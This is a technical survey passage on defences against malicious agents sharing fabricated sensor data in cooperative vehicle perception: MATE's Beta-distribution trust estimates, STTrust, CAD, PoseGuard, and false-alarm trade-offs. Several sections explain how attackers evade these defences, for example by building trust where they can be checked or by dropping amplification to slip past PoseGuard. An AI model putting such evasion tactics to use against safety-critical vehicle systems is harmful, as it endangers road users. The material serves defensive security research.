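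$$\Delta L = K_a \ln\frac{P_D}{(2\pi)^{n/2}\,\phi\,\sqrt{|R|}} + K_b \ln(1-P_D)$$

where $P_D$ is the chance of detecting a real object, $\phi$ is the density of random false detections, $R$ is the measurement covariance and $n$ is the number of measured dimensions.

Suppose $P_D$ is 0.9, $\phi$ is one in a million per cubic metre, and a detector measures three coordinates with a variance of 1 m² each. One false report can then add up to 11.0 to the score, while each honest agent that doesn't report the object subtracts only 2.3, so it takes five honest agents to outweigh one attacker. With the researchers' typical values, one attacker against three honest agents could get a false object confirmed in six frames.

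The score gives a detection so much weight because a random error is very unlikely to fall exactly where the tracker predicts an object. This reasoning doesn't apply to an attack, because the attacker chooses where the false detection appears. A trust estimator has to limit how much any one report can count, and make that limit depend on which vehicle sent it.

### Trust as a distribution

MATE, the Multi-Agent Trust Estimator, keeps a separate trust estimate for every agent and every track at the fusion centre. It treats trust as a hidden quantity $\tau$ between 0 and 1 that no sensor measures directly. Each estimate is a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

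$$\tau^{\alpha-1}(1-\tau)^{\beta-1}, \qquad \text{with mean } \bar\tau = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ counts the evidence in favour and $\beta$ the evidence against. Beta(1,1) is flat, so every level of trust is equally likely. Beta(20,20) has the same mean of 0.5 but a narrow peak, because it is based on a lot of evidence that is evenly split. A single trust score would not distinguish between agents with these two distributions.

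The starting values can carry prior knowledge. An operator might give a well-guarded roadside unit a higher starting trust than an unknown car.

Between frames, MATE lets each distribution drift back towards its prior, since old evidence says less about an agent that may have been hacked in the meantime. A simple form of such a drift is

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + (1-\gamma)\alpha_0, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + (1-\gamma)\beta_0$$

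where $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$ are the prior values and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. The drift matters most for an agent that turns malicious after a long honest record. Suppose an agent has gained 0.8 units of positive evidence in each of 1,000 frames, or 100 s at ten frames per second, and then starts to lose 2.4 units per frame. Without drift, its mean trust would take another 33 s to fall below 0.5. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, it takes three frames, because the agent can never store more than 8 units of credit.

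But forgetting also helps attackers, because trust in an agent that has just been caught returns most of the way to neutral if the agent produces no new evidence for a couple of seconds.

### Turning sightings into evidence

MATE first uses each agent's field of view, traced from its LiDAR data, to work out which tracks the agent ought to report.

It then compares this expectation with the agent's actual report and produces what Hallyburton and Pajic call a pseudomeasurement of trust. This consists of a value $v$, from 0 for disagreement to 1 for agreement, and a confidence $c$, also between 0 and 1. The same comparison provides evidence about both the track and the agent:

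| What happens | Evidence about the track | Evidence about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports a track in its view | For | For if the track is trusted, against if it is not |
| Agent fails to report a track in its view | Against | Against if the track is trusted, for if it is not |
| Track lies outside the agent's view and the agent does not report it | None | None |

The last row is what MAST's undefended fusion centre lacked.

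How far to trust a track depends on which agents are trustworthy, and vice versa, so MATE alternates between the two. It updates its trust in the tracks while holding its trust in the agents fixed, then does the reverse. The idea comes from Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that estimates several unknowns one at a time, treating the others as known.

### The update

For either kind of estimate, the new evidence adds to the two parameters:

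$$\alpha' = \alpha + \sum_i w_i c_i v_i, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \sum_i w_i c_i (1-v_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is 1 for agreement and larger for disagreement. An agent that starts at Beta(1,1) has a mean trust of 0.5. One contradiction with a confidence of 0.8 and a threefold weight adds 2.4 to $\beta$, which gives Beta(1,3.4) and lowers the mean to 1/4.4 = 0.23. If we ignore the drift, ten agreements with a confidence of 0.8 then add 8 to $\alpha$, which gives Beta(9,3.4) and raises the mean to 9/12.4 = 0.73. Three such agreements would return the mean to its starting value of 0.5.

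Contradictory evidence needs the heavier weight because even a malicious agent agrees with the others about most objects. If an agent reports nine real cars and one false one in every frame, and all the evidence has the same confidence, its mean trust settles at 0.9 with equal weights and at 0.75 with a threefold weight. With the threefold weight, mean trust falls below 0.5 only if more than a quarter of the evidence is contradictory. An honest agent that misses more than a quarter of the objects in its view would also fall below 0.5, so the weight can't be raised very far.

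An attacker who adds one well-placed car would therefore keep a fairly good reputation, but the track's own trust estimate should expose the false car. Suppose the roadside sensor at the T-junction reports a nonexistent car in a place that two vehicles can see. All three agents have a trust distribution of Beta(4,1), with a mean of 0.8, and each agent's evidence about the track has a confidence of 0.8. The track's trust distribution starts at Beta(1,1). The sensor's evidence adds 0.8 to the first parameter, and the vehicles' contrary evidence, which totals 1.6 and counts three times, adds 4.8 to the second. After one frame, the track's mean trust is 1.8/7.6 ≈ 0.24.

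MATE then updates its trust in the agents. The sensor has reported a track that is probably false, so its value is 0.24. With the same confidence and weight, the sensor's mean trust falls from 0.80 to 0.62, while that of the two vehicles stays at about 0.79. In the next frame, the sensor's support for the car counts for less.

The calculation would be the same if the car were real and both vehicles had failed to detect it, so MATE cannot tell these cases apart in one frame. It relies on honest detectors making different mistakes from frame to frame, while an attacker has to keep reporting the same false object to make it last.

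Trust gained or lost where agents can check one another also applies where they can't. If the roadside sensor has lost trust by reporting nonexistent cars where other agents can see, its report of a hidden oncoming car counts for less. This is the main advantage over a purely local comparison, but a patient attacker can exploit it by building trust with accurate reports wherever others can check, then sending false ones where they can't.

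### Letting trust into the fusion

MATE uses its estimates in two ways. It flags tracks with low trust, so the rest of the system doesn't treat them as ordinary objects. It also scales each agent's effect on a track's position by multiplying the Kalman gain by the agent's mean trust:

$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + \bar\tau K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}})$$

In the earlier Kalman filter example, a predicted position of 20.0 m and a measurement of 20.6 m, with $K$ = 2/3, gave an estimate of 20.4 m. If the measurement comes from an agent with a trust of 0.23, the estimate moves only to 20.09 m. An ordinary filter would make the same small correction if the agent had stated a variance of 5.6 m² instead of 0.5 m².

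In covariance intersection, an agent can dominate the result by claiming to be extremely accurate. This method closes that gap by capping the gain at the level of trust in the agent, however small an error the agent claims.

Scaling alone would not be enough against a false object that only one agent reports. With a gain of 0.15, ten consistent reports move a stationary estimate 81% of the way to the attacker's chosen position, because no other agent's measurements correct it. Flagging deals with such tracks. Scaling is more useful for real objects that honest agents also report, because their measurements keep correcting the position.

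### Three attacks on four agents

To score the fused list, Hallyburton and Pajic use OSPA (optimal subpattern assignment), which combines position errors, false objects and missed objects in one number. For $m$ objects in one list and $n$ in the other, with $m \le n$, it is

$$\text{OSPA} = \left[\frac{1}{n}\left(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\min\!\big(L,\,\lVert x_i-y_{\pi(i)}\rVert\big)^p + (n-m)\,L^p\right)\right]^{1/p}$$

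The minimum over $\pi$ selects the best possible pairing of tracks and real objects. Each pair counts as its distance, up to a limit $L$, and each object left unpaired counts as the full $L$. The exponent $p$ sets how much weight large errors get. Lower scores are better.

For example, with $L$ = 10 m and $p$ = 1, if three real cars each have a track 0.5 m away, OSPA is 0.5 m. Adding one false car raises it to (1.5 + 10)/4 = 2.9 m. In a scene with 20 real cars, the same false car raises it only from 0.5 to 0.95 m. Like the counts in the MAST experiments, the score also does not depend on where the false car is.

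The case studies used simulated scenes with four agents. With one malicious agent, MATE removed 94% of the error caused by the attack. This percentage compares the reduction in OSPA with the increase due to the attack:

$$\frac{\text{OSPA}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{OSPA}_{\text{defended}}}{\text{OSPA}_{\text{attacked}} - \text{OSPA}_{\text{clean}}}$$

With two malicious agents out of four, MATE removed 76% of the error. That is surprisingly good without an honest majority, although the remaining share is four times as large.

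In the remaining case, an agent hid real objects. Other agents still reported them, so the fused result barely changed, which is consistent with the MAST experiments. OSPA would hardly have changed either. But the agent repeatedly failed to report trusted tracks in its own field of view, so trust in it fell. Detecting such an agent is useful because the next object it hides might be one that no other agent can see.

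These are individual cases, so they show how the method works better than they show how often it would succeed.

### When half the agents are malicious

*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, by Yang and Lv (2021), explains why the case with two attackers is delicate. They prove that when an attacker controls $q$ of $N$ sensors measuring the same distance, the true distance can be recovered from the data only if $q < N/2$. If two sensors report 20 m and two report 25 m, either pair could be correct, and no calculation on these four numbers can show which.

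MATE can do well when two of four agents are attackers, as long as the attackers don't coordinate. If each attacker invents different cars, only one agent reports each false car, and up to three agents contradict it. Hallyburton and Pajic list coordination between attackers as a limitation of the method.

Because contradictions carry more weight, a pair of colluding insiders might do more harm by hiding a real object than by inventing one. Suppose all four agents can see the same place, the confidence is 0.8 throughout, and contradictions count threefold. If two agents report a car there and two deny it, the car's track has a mean trust of 2.6/8.4 = 0.31. This low trust is correct if the two attackers invented the car. If they are denying a real car, the fusion centre gives the real car low trust and then lowers its trust in the two honest agents for reporting it.

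Prior knowledge can help decide between conflicting reports because it comes from outside them. The 2024 study by Hallyburton and Pajic found that informative priors made it considerably faster to identify trustworthy and untrustworthy agents. A wrong prior would presumably make the defence misjudge agents sooner.

### False fields of view and sparse traffic

The researchers also assume that the fields of view are genuine. An insider that can falsify its field of view can easily hide objects. If it reports that a lorry blocks its view of the oncoming car, the fusion centre will not expect it to report the car and will not trust it less for failing to do so. Claiming to see more than it does would let the insider contradict reports of real objects outside its view. The fusion centre could compare the claimed view with what neighbouring agents report about the lorry, but this cross-check also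 needs overlapping views.

Sparse traffic also limits these defences. With only two agents, every disagreement is one against one, and where agents' fields of view don't overlap, there is no independent evidence to check their reports. In both cases trust stays near its prior, so the protection depends on how well that prior was chosen.

Finally, Hallyburton and Pajic have no proof that the alternating updates converge to the right answer. Gibbs sampling has well-understood convergence properties under suitable conditions, but MATE uses the same alternating structure without drawing random samples, so those results don't automatically apply. An early mistake could reinforce itself if the estimator assigns low trust to an honest agent, then to the real objects that agent reports, and then counts those reports as further evidence against the agent. Drift towards the prior should weaken this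 loop but doesn't rule it out.

Other methods do have guarantees, but they need stronger assumptions. Yang and Lv choose the group of $N-q$ sensors whose readings lie closest together and average them. They prove that the error is at most three times the largest measurement noise if fewer than half the sensors are malicious and all of them measure the same quantity. Four agents with different views of a junction don't measure the same quantity.

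Cavorsi, Akgun and colleagues, in *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots*, go further and allow malicious robots to outnumber honest ones. Their fusion centre answers a yes-or-no question from one noisy report per robot, and one of their two algorithms provably minimises the probability of error. The limit of one half doesn't apply here because the centre also receives separate, noisy observations of which robots are trustworthy. Hallyburton and Pajic object that methods of this kind take the trust observations as given and offer no way to obtain them from real sensor data. MATE adds this step, which is the hardest one to prove anything about.

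### Trust without a fusion centre

MATE needs a fusion centre that nobody has compromised. The drone study by Hallyburton and Pajic removes this requirement by having each drone keep its own trust estimates for its neighbours and their tracks. The drone then weights what they send by their mean trust. Two drones can therefore reach different conclusions about a third, depending on what each has seen of it.

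Downward-facing cameras make the task easier than it is on a road. The researchers assume that nothing blocks the view between the drone and the ground, so they can calculate the field of view from the camera's position and lens, without ray tracing. A packet with the drone's position, its camera settings and one track takes only 3,448 bits, or about 35 kbit/s at ten packets per second. Twenty tracks in the same format would take about 0.4 Mbit/s.

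In simulation, a higher density of drones made trust easier to estimate and the network more resilient. Accurate priors also mattered a good deal, and the method falls back on them where fields of view hardly overlap. The study doesn't model delayed or lost messages, on the grounds that buffering can handle them. That seems reasonable for slow surveillance, but a car at a junction can't wait long for a missing message.

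### Adding motion and identity

An estimator like MATE gets little evidence against an attacker who behaves well wherever others can see, as in Pretend Benign. STTrust, the defence that Lin and colleagues published alongside the faster version of that attack, instead checks each agent's data for inconsistencies with what the same agent sent a moment earlier.

STTrust works on feature maps and first rejects any collaborator's map that clearly conflicts with the ego vehicle's own. It then marks where the collaborator's map indicates an object and compares these marks with those from the previous frame, after correcting for the movement of the ego vehicle and of the objects. A frame counts as good if the overlap (IoU) is at least 0.45, as a serious anomaly if it is 0.30 or less, and as a mild anomaly if it is in between.

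The last stage keeps a record for each identity. A new collaborator starts with a trust score of 0 and must produce five good frames in a row before the ego vehicle uses its data. After that, a mild anomaly lowers trust by 0.1 and a serious one by 0.5, and the vehicle accepts data only if trust is at least 0.8. One serious anomaly or two mild ones within the last 11 observations suspend the collaborator until it has produced four good frames in a row and regained enough trust. Near-continuous serious anomalies lead to a permanent ban. Unlike MATE, STTrust never gives an agent partial influence and either accepts or rejects each message.

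Tests on *OPV2V* show what each stage contributes. The table gives the percentage of attackers' messages rejected and honest ones accepted.

| Checks in use | Original attack rejected | Faster attack rejected | Honest data accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the ego vehicle only | almost none | almost none | nearly 100% |
| Plus motion check, one strict threshold | 90.1% | 80.9% | 71% |
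| Plus motion check, only serious anomalies rejected | 80.3% | 38.5% | 94–96% |
| Full STTrust, with identity record | 99.9% | 95.1% | 70% |

Adding the record of past behaviour to the strict motion check catches most of the attacks that the check alone misses, and rejects about one percentage point more of the honest data. Most of the loss of honest data comes from the check's strict threshold, which rejects nearly three in ten honest messages.

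On OPV2V, STTrust recovered almost all the detection accuracy lost to the original attack, raising AP at IoU 0.5 from 0.53 to 0.88, compared with 0.89 for a perfect defence. GLST reached 0.59. On V2XSet, STTrust raised AP from 0.56 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 for a perfect defence. On V2V4Real, it matched the perfect defence exactly, but the only other car there is the attacker, so a defence that rejected every message would have scored the same.

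Lin and colleagues also tested attackers who strike only occasionally, which should help them evade any defence that discounts older evidence. STTrust still rejected almost all of them. But when the attack was active in only one frame in five, AP at IoU 0.7 was 0.79 without a defence and 0.78 with STTrust, so discarding honest data reduced accuracy slightly more than blocking the attack improved it.

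Position errors are a bigger problem. Random noise of 0.2 m in the collaborators' reported positions cut the share of honest data accepted from 72.6% to 4.4%. Lin and colleagues consider this reasonable because AP at IoU 0.7 was 0.59 with both STTrust and a perfect defence, so the noisy data could add little. That holds for a measure as strict as IoU 0.7, but a vehicle would still benefit from knowing about a hidden car even if its reported position was off by 0.2 m.

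It's also unclear how long the motion check will keep working, because it exploits the fact that Pretend Benign doesn't try to make false objects move naturally. When Lin and colleagues made the attack's changes more similar from frame to frame, STTrust still rejected over 98.5% of attacks, but they caution that other ways of imitating natural motion might succeed more often. A false car that follows a planned trajectory, the kind that gets past a tracker, would be a harder test.

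Lin and colleagues group MATE with the defences that add historical evidence and consider such defences insufficient against Pretend Benign. However, their experiments compare STTrust only with ROBOSAC, FLD and GLST. Including MATE would need a different system, because MATE works on tracks and not on feature maps.

Both methods depend on recognising an agent when it returns. V2X privacy rules make this harder, because a vehicle that changes its short-lived certificate looks like a new vehicle. In MATE, a distrusted car with a new certificate would return to its prior trust score, which is 0.5 if nothing is known about it. In STTrust, it would return to 0 and need about half a second, at ten frames per second, to be accepted again. Roadside units don't need to hide their movements, so they can keep one identity and build up a long record.

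## The trade-off between catching attacks and performing well without them

STTrust's motion check catches more Pretend Benign messages with a strict threshold than with a lenient one, but it also rejects far more good data. Which threshold is better depends on how common attacks are, how much harm a missed attack does, and how much the vehicle loses by rejecting good data.

### Reading a detection rate

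Most defences compute an anomaly score $s$ for a message, an agent or an object, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\theta$. This gives

$$\text{detection rate} = P(s>\theta \mid \text{attack}), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = P(s>\theta \mid \text{no attack})$$

Raising $\theta$ lowers both rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left, where the defence never raises an alarm, to the top right, where it always does. Random guessing gives the diagonal between these two corners, and a good defence's curve rises steeply near the left edge.

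The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random attacked case scores higher than a random clean one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect defence. But the AUC also covers false-alarm rates that no vehicle would use, such as 50%, so researchers often compare defences at a fixed rate, commonly 5%. They set the threshold so that 5% of clean cases exceed it, then measure the percentage of attacks that exceed it. A defence that catches only 5% of attacks at this threshold is no better than guessing.

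A false-alarm rate of 5% is still high for a car, because at ten checks a second it means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The table shows how a defence that catches 80% of attacks at this rate performs as its threshold rises. It assumes that the scores of clean and attacked cases both follow bell curves of the same width.

| False-alarm rate | Average time between false alarms | Detection rate |
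|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 s | 80% |
| 1% | 10 s | 56% |
| 0.1% | 100 s | 27% |
| 0.01% | 17 min | 11% |

Real scores may give better or worse results than this, but a good result at 5% is weak evidence of good performance at the rates a vehicle would need.

A ROC curve also depends on the attack. When Zhang and colleagues limited how many of their false points could lie behind a surface that should have blocked the laser, CARLO's detection rate fell from 77.7% to 63.8% and its false-alarm rate rose from 3.9% to 14.7%. The attack's success rate fell by only 5.6 percentage points.

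### When attacks are rare

If a share $q$ of frames is under attack, and a defence has detection rate $D$ and false-alarm rate $F$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{Dq}{Dq+F(1-q)}$$

Zhang and colleagues report a 91.5% detection rate and a 3% false-alarm rate for CAD. If one frame in 10,000 were under attack, a defence with these rates would catch an average of 0.9 attacked frames and raise 300 false alarms per 10,000 frames, so only about 0.3% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%. This is an illustration, not a forecast for CAD, because CAD's false-alarm rate was measured on frames that were under attack.

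One attacked frame in 10,000 is also a pessimistic guess. At ten frames a second, it means an attacked frame every 17 minutes of driving. Real attacks would presumably be rarer and come in bursts, so for most drivers an even smaller share of alarms would be real.

Such a defence can still be useful, but the right response to an alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 300 false alarms for every 0.9 real ones, responding to every alarm is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than about 330 times the harm of a needless response. Ignoring one agent's data for a tenth of a second on an open road could easily meet that condition. Revoking a roadside unit's certificate after a single alarm probably would not, and nor would emergency braking.

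### Evidence from several frames

A vehicle can wait for repeated alarms before it does anything drastic. Suppose a defence flags 80% of attacked frames and 5% of clean ones, and the vehicle responds only when at least five of the ten frames in a second are flagged. If errors in different frames are independent, the vehicle detects 99.4% of attacks that last the whole second, and it responds when there is no attack about once every 4.4 hours.

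Short attacks leave less time to collect evidence. PosePert can create a false lane change by altering only three frames. Requiring two alarms in three frames would catch 90% of such attacks under the same assumptions, but would produce a false response about every 41 s.

Independence is the weak point. An honest roadside sensor with a constant heading error misplaces objects in every frame, so waiting only confirms the false alarm. For $n$ scores with equal variance in which every pair has correlation $\rho$, averaging reduces the noise as much as averaging

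$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent scores would. Ten frames with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones.

MATE faces this problem because its update adds each frame's evidence as if it were new. A detector that misses the same partly hidden car in ten frames loses trust ten times for one mistake. Hallyburton and Pajic also treat the trust in each agent and each track as independent. They acknowledge that these may be correlated, but know of no efficient way to model the full joint distribution.

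Combining different kinds of evidence can help where adding more frames does not. He and colleagues found that removing any one of GLST's three measures of agreement hardly changed accuracy against one attacker but clearly reduced it against two. However, all three measures use the same feature maps, and two depend on the ego vehicle's view, so a single error could still affect more than one of them.

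### How honest errors resemble attacks

A defence has to tolerate the errors that honest agents make, so an attack that causes errors within that tolerance can go undetected. For example, a badly calibrated sensor shifts every object it reports, much as an agent with a falsified position does. When Zhang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.2 m and 0.2 degrees to the vehicles' positions and headings, CAD's detection rate fell by 3.1 percentage points and its false-alarm rate rose by 0.2 percentage points. CAD tolerates such noise much better than STTrust does, partly because CAD ignores small conflicts.

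Timing errors can look like an attack that shifts objects. In Zhang and colleagues' test with delayed frames, correcting for motion also raised the share of missed objects that CAD found from 15% to 40%.

Rain, fog or a dirty lens can make an honest agent miss a car within its field of view, as if it were deliberately hiding the car. Bad weather also affects all nearby agents at once, so their mistakes are correlated and agreement between them is weaker evidence that they are right. Zhang and colleagues' tests of honest errors cover timing, position, distance and object size, but not weather.

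Occlusion can make a defence penalise honest agents if it wrongly estimates what they can see. For example, if MATE's estimate of an honest agent's field of view includes a spot hidden behind a low wall, the agent loses trust for failing to report a pedestrian there that it could not detect.

More than 80% of CAD's false alarms were easy to ignore because they were over 60 m from any honest vehicle, which gives a car more time to check again. LIFE, an earlier defence, matches objects in the camera image with objects in the LiDAR data, so a mistake by either detector can raise a false alarm. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, LIFE caught about 80% of false-point attacks but had a 26% false alarm rate.

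### What a defence costs in normal driving

A false alarm reduces accuracy only if the vehicle responds by discarding or discounting useful data. Running the same clean scenes with and without the defence measures this loss most directly. The table gives AP in percent at IoU 0.5 without an attack. A dash marks a figure missing from the main results.

| Defence | Dataset | Without defence | With defence |
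|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC, limited to three collaborators | V2X-Sim | 81.3 | 78.0 |
| MADE, both tests | V2X-Sim | 61.8 | 61.1 |
| MADE, both tests | DAIR-V2X | 65.0 | 60.6 |
| PRBI | V2X-Sim | 80.7 | – |
| GLST | *OPV2V* | 91 | – |
| CAD | *OPV2V* | – | – |
| PoseGuard | *OPV2V*, V2X-Real | – | – |

When a defence's results are reported both with and without attacks, we can calculate how common attacks must be for it to raise average accuracy. If the defence loses $L$ points on clean data and gains $G$ points under attack, the share of attacked frames must exceed $L/(L+G)$. On DAIR-V2X, MADE loses 4.4 points and gains 31.3, so the threshold is 12%. With the box test alone, it is 0.3%. On V2X-Sim, the threshold for the full method is 1.9%.

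This treats a point of AP as equally valuable with and without an attacker, which understates the value of a defence if attackers aim at the objects that matter most. Still, a defence that improves overall performance only when at least one frame in eight is under attack is hard to justify for everyday driving.

Hallyburton and Pajic ran MATE on unattacked scenes with and without the defence. They plot the results over time and describe performance as strong in both cases, but the plots don't give a single number for any loss in performance. The defence inevitably discounts some honest data, because even an honest agent rarely reaches a trust of 1. The fused track therefore responds slightly more slowly when a real car brakes. An adjustable exponent on the trust can reduce this effect.

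MATE's heavier weight for contradictions can also penalise good data. With a ninefold weight, evidence that is 90% favourable would add 0.9 to both the favourable and unfavourable sides of the trust estimate, and the agent would gain nothing from it. Hallyburton and Pajic therefore apply the extra weight only below a cut-off. They tuned such settings on simulated scenes with compromised agents, where attacks are far more common than on a real road, so the settings may lower trust too readily in normal traffic.

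PRBI probably loses little accuracy when traffic is steady, because it intervenes only if the detected objects change sharply between frames. Yu and colleagues measured how often it excludes honest vehicles, but only when 20 to 80% of vehicles were attackers. In the setting where it wrongly excluded 6% of honest vehicles, it had settled too early on an estimate of the number of attackers. It is unknown how often this would happen after an honest vehicle triggers the checks.

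GLST adjusts the weights in every frame, so it could lose more accuracy when there is no attack. With one attacker, it raised AP from 0.37 to 0.82 against Pretend Benign and from 0.04 to 0.81 against a standard gradient attack. Because AP with GLST is almost the same under two such different attacks, most of the remaining gap to 0.91 probably comes from losing the honest data the attacker would have shared and giving less weight to other honest agents. LUCIA reached 0.85 against both attacks, which suggests that GLST reduces honest agents' weights more, and a run without attackers would show whether it does.

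A defence can also reduce safety by adding delay, even if it never raises a false alarm. CAD takes 92 ms, including about 10 ms to send the maps and 15 ms for the final checks. It runs in parallel with perception, so the vehicle can act on unchecked objects at once or wait for the result. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels 1.3 m while waiting.

Defences that search for a group of honest vehicles take much longer on some frames than on others. With honest data, ROBOSAC's search usually ends after one check. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, however, it needed up to 46 checks in a single frame, while PRBI never needed more than eight. At the 27 ms per check that Li and colleagues measured, 46 checks would take 1.2 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 17 m. Limiting the number of checks prevents the longest delays, but the vehicle then falls back on its own sensors more often.

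### The test with half-metre shifts

PosePert is hard to detect without also flagging ordinary errors, because its shifts are about as large as those errors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* compares defences at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The paper's single-frame tests include shifts of up to 2 m, while its driving scenarios only go up to 0.5 m. The figures below are detection rates in percent, and those for the driving scenarios assume an attacker with full knowledge of the predictor.

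| Test | CAD | LUCIA | MADE | PoseGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame, AttFusion, *OPV2V* | 50.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 96.0 |
| Single frame, V2VNet, *OPV2V* | 46.7 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 99.3 |
| Single frame, CoBEVT, *OPV2V* | 72.7 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 98.0 |
| Single frame, AttFusion, V2X-Real | 21.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 80.5 |
| Scenario, AttFusion, *OPV2V* | 11.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 80.0 |
| Scenario, V2VNet, *OPV2V* | 8.1 | 8.2 | 7.3 | 57.6 |
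| Scenario, CoBEVT, *OPV2V* | 5.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 77.0 |
| Scenario, AttFusion, V2X-Real | 5.5 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 48.9 |

CAD caught 47 to 73% of the larger shifts on simulated data. For shifts under 0.5 m, its detection rate fell to 4.6%, no better than chance, because small shifts cover little free space. A false car on an empty road covers about 8 m² of free space. A real car that appears 0.5 m further forward covers only about 0.9 m² of new ground, and one that appears 0.5 m to the side covers 2.3 m², some of which may be out of sight behind the car. The paper gives CAD's alarm threshold as 2.7 m² in one place and 1.7 m² in another. Lowering the threshold would catch more shifts but also flag more ordinary errors.

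The same trade-off appears in the real data. On V2X-Real, the occupancy maps disagreed considerably even in frames without attacks, partly because the researchers had to estimate them without accurate map data. Keeping false alarms at 5% required a tolerant threshold, and CAD then caught only 21.5% of the larger shifts. Its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 in simulation.

ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5% of attacks because both accept a slightly shifted box as a match. MATE also counts a match as evidence in the agent's favour, so an attacker can gain trust by shifting a car's box half a metre.

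LUCIA has a different problem, which is that it averages over the whole feature map. The map has about 140,000 cells, each 0.4 m wide. A car covers about 50 of them, or less than 0.04% of the map. Elsewhere, the paper puts the altered region at about 400 cells, or 0.3%, presumably because it includes the surroundings. If $n$ of $N$ cells change, and the difference between agents there becomes $r$ times its normal size, the global average grows by a factor of

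$$1+\frac{n}{N}(r-1)$$

Altering 400 cells, with a ninefold local difference, raises the global score by only 2.3%, which normal variation between scenes easily hides. In the tests, an attack lowered LUCIA's trust score for an agent from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to change the merged result noticeably.

The comparison is less conclusive for MADE because the researchers tested only its autoencoder, not its box test. The box test might respond to a shift, but it would also have to tolerate the small corrections that honest agents make.

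### Checking one object at a time

PoseGuard avoids the dilution by comparing feature maps only around individual objects. It first selects the objects that could affect the ego vehicle's driving, for example by moving each box by about 0.5 m and checking whether the object's predicted path would then come too close to the vehicle's own. For each selected object, it compares the box from pooled data with the one from the ego vehicle's sensors alone. If the two agree closely, it accepts the object. Otherwise it crops every agent's feature map around the box and raises an alarm if the differences between agents exceed the threshold.

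Within this small region, the attack made the differences 3 to 9 times as large as normal. PoseGuard caught 96 to 99% of the single-frame attacks in simulation, and 58 to 84% in the simulated driving scenarios, across attackers with full knowledge of the predictor and attackers with query access. The scenario rate is lower partly because a shift of 0.5 m is barely more than one cell. On V2X-Real, PoseGuard caught 48.9% of the scenario attacks, but with only 45 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

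PoseGuard also raised an alarm in all 22 closed-loop runs, including those where the attack failed. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these runs, so they don't show how often PoseGuard would interrupt normal driving.

The selection steps should reduce false alarms. If one object per frame could affect the vehicle's driving, and its two boxes disagree in a tenth of clean frames, a 5% false-alarm rate in the final comparison means one false alarm every 20 s instead of every 2 s. The single-frame tests applied only the final comparison, so they do not measure this benefit or the attacks that selection might miss. For example, if the agreement check is loose enough to ignore ordinary errors, a 0.5 m shift could pass it and never reach the final comparison.

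If an alarm concerns only one car, the vehicle could also lose less coverage by using its own position for that car and keeping the agent's other data than by excluding the agent. This would not work for the hidden car at the T-junction. A real car seen only by the roadside sensor might also produce a large difference between feature maps. The driving scenarios do not cover this case, because the target was always the closest visible car. The researchers leave the response to an alarm for later work. PoseGuard adds less than 5 ms of delay per frame on a server with a powerful graphics card.

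### What the attacker can do about PoseGuard

PoseGuard mainly detects the amplification that PosePert uses to outweigh honest agents. (According to the paper's method description, PoseGuard first scales each agent's local features to the same overall size, which would remove much of this signal. The results section describes comparing raw values, which fits the findings better.) An attacker can avoid detection by leaving out the amplification and the neural network's correction. The table compares this simpler attack with the full one in single frames, with PoseGuard again set to a 5% false alarm rate.

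| Fusion model and dataset | Simple attack succeeds | Simple attack detected | Full attack succeeds | Full attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, *OPV2V* | 41.7% | 9.3% | 75.0% | 96.0% |
| V2VNet, *OPV2V* | 67.7% | 15.0% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| CoBEVT, *OPV2V* | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.3% | 98.0% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 58.0% | 9.0% | 76.0% | 80.5% |

The simple attack still succeeds in 42 to 68% of cases, although some of these would count as successes without any attack. If success and detection are independent, it succeeds unnoticed in 38 to 58% of cases, while the full attack does so in only 1 to 15%. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard would therefore choose the simple attack. On V2X-Real, amplification alone raised the success rate only from 58% to 59%, but raised PoseGuard's detection rate from 9% to 68%.

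So PoseGuard lowers the attacker's success rate but doesn't prevent the attack. It's unclear how much this protects a moving car, because the driving scenarios used only the full attack. Without amplification, the shifts might be too unreliable to create a convincing false lane change over three frames.

CAD and PoseGuard together would still miss most of the simple attacks. CAD caught 12 to 22% of them, so the two defences combined would catch at most 21 to 37%, and only if they never caught the same attack. Their combined false-alarm rate could reach 10%, or one false alarm per second at ten checks a second.

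## How far results from simulators and recorded data carry to real roads

Researchers have tested the defences against false shared data described so far, including CAD and PoseGuard, in simulators and on recordings, but not in a self-driving car in real traffic. How well the results apply to real roads depends on what each test included.

### From replay to the test track

Replay tests such as MAST's run every attack and defence on the same recorded scene, which makes comparisons fair, but the vehicle can't react. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's driving changes what its sensors measure next. The PosePert driving tests were closed-loop and ran in CARLA, following V2Xverse, a simulation platform for collaborative driving.

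Tests in a simulator and tests on recorded data can lead to different conclusions. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* found that shared perception systems coped badly with communication problems once they were driving a simulated car. It also found that more perception errors may lead to more driving violations, a link that replaying recorded data can't measure.

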